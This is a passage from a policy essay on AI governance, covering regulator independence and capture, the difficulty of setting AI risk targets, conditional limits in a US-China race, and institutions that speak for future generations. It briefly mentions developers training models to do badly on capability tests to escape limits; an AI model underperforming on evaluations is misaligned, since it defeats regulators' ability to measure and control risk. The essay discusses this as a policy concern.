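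The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach, but its evaluators would work inside the companies every day, so they would need regular rotation and a temporary ban on taking jobs there afterwards.

Regulatory capture can begin before a regulator exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, said in November that many safety groups privately agreed with a public statement against Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it.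 A regulator that recruited from these groups to avoid industry influence might still be subject to it.

Ordinary ministries are open to lobbying too, so the risk of capture is not a reason to prefer them to independent agencies. But an independent AI regulator might lack powerful defenders. In Posen's account, financial firms defended independent central banks, whereas the best-organised group around an AI regulator would be the companies it restrained. Insurers, hospitals and banks that expected to pay for AI failures might defend the regulator if they saw the danger early enough.

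### Answering to voters without an inflation target

Voters cannot dismiss a central banker, but they can see whether prices are rising. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent, and the Bank decides how to meet it. The governor has to write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point. An unelected AI regulator would be harder to justify if it also had to decide how much danger the country should accept in return for new medicines, jobs or military power.

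Congress could set that level of risk itself. In Gan's scenario, outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A cap on assessed risk resembles an inflation target, but nobody can check it against events in the same way. If the true risk of catastrophe were 5 percent a year, there would still be a 60 percent chance of ten years without one, and a regulator that had promised to keep the risk below 0.1 percent would then appear to have succeeded.

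Under the July version of FRONTIER, verifiers instead judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $200 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent should pass the model, while one who puts the chance at 3 percent should fail it, and no existing test could reliably show which estimate is right. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so an official could include the value of staying ahead of China.

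The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources companies put into development. Officials could at least measure computing power. Central banks once tried a similar approach, targeting the money supply because they thought it predicted inflation, but the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that such relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. Developers under a limit on computing power would look for methods that needed less of it, and those under a limit on test scores might train models to do badly on the tests.

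AI therefore has possible targets, but none as good as inflation, which weakens the case for giving a regulator the final word. Britain's climate law offers a compromise. The regulator could publish its judgement, and the president could overrule it only with written reasons and for perhaps 90 days at a time. The regulator would be less insulated from politics, but voters would see a risky decision while they could still object. They would find it harder to judge an override based on secret intelligence.

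An insulated regulator could also be too cautious. The public would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it had approved, but few people would notice that a medicine arrived late because it had rejected a model. Elected politicians are better able to represent people who want such benefits soon, which is another reason to let them override the regulator.

### Binding one country in a race

A law that slows American companies regardless of what China does would be a mistake in a simple prisoner's dilemma, because China would race anyway. In a stag hunt, the same law would give China the assurance it needed to slow down too.

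Because nobody knows which game the countries are playing, a conditional law may be safer. Congress could limit development only for as long as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to similar limits. If the United States could lift its own limits before China gained from a breach, China would be choosing between both countries limiting development and both racing, and it would prefer the limits in either game. The condition would need careful wording, since American companies would gain from any finding that China had cheated.

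Insulating a regulator from politics can make such a bargain harder. A president negotiating with China needs to be able to offer limits and withdraw them, but an independent regulator might refuse to do either. The SAFE AI Act would allow but not require CAISI to limit growth, so a president could tighten the limits in exchange for Chinese concessions. China might reasonably doubt that limits so easy to change would last. One solution would be to give the regulator sole charge of safety standards, which protect Americans whatever China does, and leave limits on speed to elected leaders. Abandoning an agreed limit early would then require a vote in Congress.

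American negotiators would also need a domestic law to make their promises believable. The export controls the government used against Anthropic in June restrict who can obtain a technology but do not limit how fast a company develops the next one. Evaluators inside the companies could show that American limits were working if the two governments found a way to share the evidence without sharing the models.

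## Institutions that speak for future people

Independent regulators and binding rules help governments plan further ahead by limiting what elected politicians can decide. Another approach leaves decisions with politicians but gives someone the job of pointing out their later consequences. Since the 1990s, several democracies have set up a commissioner, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee for this purpose. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes the powers and resources of the four institutions in the table.

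| | Strongest power | Annual budget | Staff | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Delay a bill while assessing it | About €400,000 | Up to 4 | Vacant after 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations | Suspend official decisions that harmed the environment | Under €1 million | 35 | Reduced to a deputy's post from 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Draft resolutions that bind the government if parliament passes them | About €70,000 for research | 4 | Permanent since 2000 |
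| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Make public bodies explain why they reject its advice | About £1.6 million | 27 | In its second term |

### Two strong offices that did not last

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commission for future generations in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was the only person to lead it. He saw almost every bill and could decide how long he needed to assess it, which in effect let him delay legislation and gave him leverage over ministers with budget deadlines. He rarely used this power because a simple majority could abolish his post, but he privately threatened a delay to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

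Rose and Hoffmann count 166 attempts by the commission to pass or amend laws, 93 of them successful. That is a lot for an office of about five people, though some of those laws would probably have passed anyway. The schools law also helped children who were already alive, so it is weak evidence of whether the Knesset would make sacrifices for people not yet born.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post empty and abolished the commission four years later. Members complained about its cost and interference in their work, according to FDSD, a British foundation that studies democracy and sustainability. One member objected that the commission had gone beyond supplying facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The commission cost only €400,000 a year, so the interference probably mattered more.

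Hungary's parliament created its ombudsman almost unanimously in 2007, after supporters narrowed the job to environmental matters to win enough votes. Sándor Fülöp, who took office in May 2008, could investigate complaints, challenge laws in the Constitutional Court and suspend harmful official decisions pending review. In his first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. Its early successes were mostly local, such as stopping a planning change that would have led to more building and pollution in one Budapest district and making a factory control its noise.

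Parliament could remove the ombudsman only by a two-thirds vote, but this rule gave little protection after Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in 2010. The new majority placed the office under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and Fülöp resigned in 2012. His successors have formally kept most of the old powers but need the commissioner's agreement to use them.

### Finland's committee

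Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993, partly because it does not threaten anyone. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament, and they do not handle routine legislation. Once per parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on long-term issues, and the committee writes parliament's reply. It also assesses new technologies.

Rose and Hoffmann judge the committee's influence on particular laws to be indirect and weak. Its reply arrives late in the term, leaving the government little time to act on it. The committee may have more effect on its own members, two of whom later became prime minister. But ambitious politicians who already cared about the future may have been more likely to join.

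Finnish officials also make use of the electoral calendar. Ministries are supposed to publish their assessments of the future about six months before an election, so that parties can draw on them in their manifestos. Senior officials then list the problems that the next government will face, in time for coalition talks. Elections may make politicians focus on whatever is in front of them, but this schedule brings long-term problems to their attention while they are deciding what to do in government.

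### Wales and the road it did not build

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies, from ministries to health boards, to set long-term goals and take reasonable steps to meet them. A commissioner advises these bodies, monitors their progress and can formally review their conduct. A body that rejects a review's recommendations must publish its reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, conducted two such reviews in seven years.

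The best evidence that any of these offices changed a major decision is the Welsh government's cancellation of a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport in 2019. Howe had argued that the road was incompatible with the act and that the money would do more good in public transport. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues) reports that the first minister, Mark Drakeford, publicly confirmed that the act had been instrumental in the decision.

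Drakeford had other reasons for cancelling the road. When he announced the decision, he put the cost first. The planning inspector had recommended building the road, but Drakeford said he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector did. A different first minister with the same law and commissioner might have built it. Cancelling the road also saved the government money at once, so it was easier than a policy investment.

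Evaluations of the act as a whole are lukewarm. Audit Wales, the public spending watchdog, found in 2025 that practice varied widely between public bodies and that the health system needed to improve more than most. It concluded that the act was not driving the intended system-wide change. In Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), a committee of the Welsh parliament complains that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first and that the act gives nobody the power to hold them to account. The committee wants the government to reform the act before the 2030 election.

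Wales's duty to think ahead has not protected spending on prevention from the demands of patients who need treatment today. Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* reports that the health service takes 49 percent of the Welsh government's budget, up from 34 percent before 1999, and that almost none of the health money pays for measures that would reduce illness a generation from now. An ageing population would have raised treatment costs under any law.

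### The United Nations declaration and work on AI

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which the Welsh commissioner's team had helped shape. It commits governments to take the interests of future people into account but creates no legal duty or penalty. The General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028. The United States and China both joined the consensus, but neither had to give anything up, so their support is weak evidence that either would accept limits on AI.

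At the same summit, governments adopted a separate agreement on digital technology, which led the General Assembly to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel cannot inspect laboratories or restrain companies, but it can give governments a shared account of the risks, which would help if they were racing because they disagreed about the danger.

National bodies have mostly studied or discussed AI. The Finnish committee has published reports on AI and humanoid robots, and parliamentary committees for the future from several countries devoted much of their world summits in 2023 and 2025 to AI and digital technology. In Wales, Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) includes AI in the commissioner's work on the economy. The commissioner could influence how Welsh hospitals and councils use AI, but the UK Parliament would pass any law on the most powerful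 models.

Israel's commission had the widest legal powers over technology, but it closed long before today's AI systems existed. Its mandate also excluded foreign and security policy. An office with the same limit could comment on AI in schools but not on chip exports, military AI or talks with a rival, the decisions that matter most in a race between countries.

### Four reforms from John and MacAskill

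John and MacAskill think politics is not yet ready for powerful institutions that represent future people, and they cite Israel and Hungary as evidence. They therefore recommend three modest reforms that governments could adopt now and one radical reform for the distant future.

The first is a set of **research institutes** inside government that choose their own subjects and report on long-term trends. John and MacAskill point to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies. By one estimate, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed the office to save roughly $22 million a year. The estimate is loose because other people also doubted those fuels, but even 1% of it would have paid for the office for 27 years. Members of Congress could see the office's cost in the budget, but not the money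 it had saved.

**Posterity impact statements** would require legislators to publish a bill's expected long-term effects, much as developers in many countries must report on environmental damage. The only penalty for a harmful bill might be embarrassment, or the government might have to pay an insurance premium against the expected harm. A bill in Britain's House of Lords would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law.

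A requirement like this could also delay safeguards. American environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. If an AI safety law needed a similar statement before it could pass, companies opposed to it could challenge every one of the statement's forecasts. An exemption for temporary safeguards would reduce this risk.

A **futures assembly** would consist of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary. Members would not need votes or campaign money, so they would avoid two of the usual pressures to favour the short term.

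The radical proposal is a **second chamber** of parliament that represents only future people. No law could pass without its consent. Most members would again be citizens chosen by lot. Decades later, the government would set their pensions based on how well their decisions had turned out.

John examines such delayed rewards more closely in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. Each assembly would decide the bonus of the one that sat 30 years earlier, knowing that another assembly would decide its own bonus 30 years later. If everyone expects later assemblies to reward foresight, each has a reason to show it. But John acknowledges that the same arrangement could sustain other expectations, including corrupt ones.

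The scheme also depends on a promise that governments find hard to keep. Suppose a member will receive a £100,000 bonus in 30 years and has a discount factor of 0.97 a year. The bonus is worth about £40,000 today if payment is certain. If there is a 10 percent chance at each of six elections that a new government scraps the scheme, the bonus is worth about £21,000. With a 20 percent chance at each election, it is worth about £10,500, and a company that wanted a favourable vote could easily offer more.

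### Caney's package

Caney prefers several small reforms that support one another. A new government would have to publish a statement of its long-term plans. Parliament would debate the statement on a special day each year, and a committee for the future would examine the government's record. An independent council would supply evidence, and public bodies would measure their performance over longer periods.

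His package is meant to make neglect of the future embarrassing while leaving elected politicians in charge. A government without an AI policy would have to say so early in its term, and its opponents could quote the statement at the next election. This works only if voters or journalists care. Finland already has something close to the committee and the long-term report, but their influence is modest even though Finnish politics is unusually open to expert advice.

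Another proposal, from the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli, would give more power to members of parliament who are worried about the future. A minority, perhaps a third of the legislature, could delay a bill until after the next election or force a referendum on it. These members would be elected, so nobody could call them outsiders. But Averchenkova and colleagues warn that a minority could abuse the rule to block laws it disliked for other reasons. For example, opponents of AI safeguards could delay them by arguing that future people need the medicines AI might discover.

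### Whether governments follow citizens' assemblies

Nobody has yet set up a permanent assembly of the kind John and MacAskill describe, but governments have often asked temporary ones for advice. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear from experts before they vote. In a book summarised by the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), the political scientist Graham Smith argues that such participation is the most effective democratic answer to short-termism.

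The best-known success is Ireland's citizens' assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters agreed by 66 percent to 34 in May 2018. This shows that an assembly can help politicians with a decision they find politically risky, but abortion is not mainly a question about the distant future.

The same assembly's advice on climate change is a better test. Members supported higher carbon taxes, and the government later scheduled yearly increases up to 2030. But 89 percent also wanted a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, which the government did not introduce. Irish farmers are well organised, so the result fits Jacobs's account of policy investment.

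France's 150-member climate convention raised higher expectations and disappointed more people. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". When the members delivered 149 proposals in 2020, he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many others. Members later rated the government's use of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Voters do not always follow an assembly either. In 2005, 58 percent of voters in British Columbia, Canada, supported a new electoral system that an assembly had designed, but the rules required 60 percent. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes based on a later assembly's work, although the government had altered the wording. Since governments usually decide when to call an assembly and what to ask it, even a high success rate would partly reflect their choice of questions.

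Timing can matter as much as willingness to listen. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI in Europe, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act in December 2023. The citizens' advice could influence how officials applied the law but came too late to change its main rules.

### Who can speak for people not yet born

A member of parliament can claim to speak for voters because they chose that member and can replace them. Future people cannot choose or replace a commissioner who claims to represent them, so the commissioner may simply be adding a second vote for his or her own opinions.

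In *Who should represent future generations in climate planning*, Byskov and Hyams propose a test of "hypothetical acceptance", meaning whether future people would accept a candidate as their representative. The test would rule out someone with a financial interest in ignoring future people, such as an AI investor who planned to sell within a year. It cannot settle the choice between two sincere candidates who disagree about what future people need.

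Living citizens can also authorise the office, even if future people cannot. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of six countries in which more than three-quarters of respondents supported institutions for future generations. Support might fall if such an office blocked something popular. Still, the approval of living citizens seems sufficient for a body that only gives advice, because elected politicians can ignore the advice. A body with a veto needs a stronger justification, as the Knesset's complaints about Shoham suggest.

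The second difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what future people will want. Some needs are safe to assume, including clean air, food and security. Beyond that, Thompson suggests in *Representing future generations* that the present generation should act as a trustee of the democratic process, leaving later citizens able to govern themselves, whatever they decide. Shoham worked on a similar principle. He tried to keep as many choices open as possible and opposed decisions that would severely restrict them.

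Applied to AI, this principle is clear about some dangers, because human extinction would end all choice and a permanent dictatorship supported by AI would end most of it. It is less useful for deciding what to do about the race itself. One trustee might support a pause because a mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible, while another might oppose it because an authoritarian rival could win and abolish free elections. They would agree about what future citizens need but disagree about the risks, so a representative of future people could not settle the argument without better evidence.

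### Too weak to matter or too strong to survive

Some philosophers doubt that a short-sighted democracy would ever create a strong institution to protect future people, since the politicians who would have to vote for it are the ones it would restrain. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, tests this against eight institutions set up for that purpose. Israel and Hungary created the two strongest during hard economic times, when the theory implies this was least likely, but keeping them proved harder than creating them.

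Rose scores each body's formal powers out of 21. Hungary's original ombudsman scores 19 and Israel's commission 15, and neither survived. The Welsh body scores 12 and still operates. But the weakest body, a French council that scores 6, disappeared too. Its president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 in protest at nuclear tests, and the government never replaced him. Malta's guardian survives on about €70,000 a year, although all its members resigned in 2015 because they had too little money to do their job.

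Rose concludes that guardians last longest when they have moderate powers, a firm legal basis and some mutual dependence with politicians, but eight cases are too few to be sure. All four abolished bodies ended close to a change of government, so a new majority may have mattered as much as their powers. Rose also measures only what each body was allowed to do, not what it achieved.

How long an office survives is an incomplete measure of its success, because laws can outlast the office that promoted them. Israel's commission averaged almost 19 successful initiatives a year for five years, and abolishing it did not repeal them. If the most important decisions about AI fall within the next few years, a strong office that lasted one term might do more good than a weak one that lasted thirty years. But it would have to start quickly, and Wales took more than three years to go from a formal proposal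 to a working commissioner.

### Whether the unborn are the right constituency for AI

Most of these institutions grew out of concern about environmental damage, much of which will affect people who are not yet alive. But if very capable AI systems arrive by 2028, an early disaster would endanger today's voters and their children. An office that represents future people might then lead politicians to treat an immediate danger as a distant one.

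In practice, these institutions have also spoken for living people. Shoham agreed to represent living children, and the Welsh commissioner's reports often discuss young people and the later lives of today's adults. A mandate to examine serious consequences beyond the next election, whoever suffers them, would avoid the problem of separating future people from living ones. It would also be easier to defend to voters, since many of them would benefit.

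The interests of living and future people can diverge over AI. Suppose a five-year delay would cut the risk of human extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent but also postpone new medicines by five years. An 80-year-old with heart disease might reasonably oppose the delay. Someone born in 2100 would have much more reason to support it, because the medicines would be available long before then if humanity survived. An office that spoke only for the unborn would always recommend waiting in such cases, and elected politicians would still have to decide how much the patient's loss should count.

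A spokesman for the future also has no influence over a foreign rival. A leader who fully accepted the spokesman's advice might still race because they distrusted the rival. The spokesman could not judge whether that distrust was justified without access to secret intelligence, which Israel's commission did not have.
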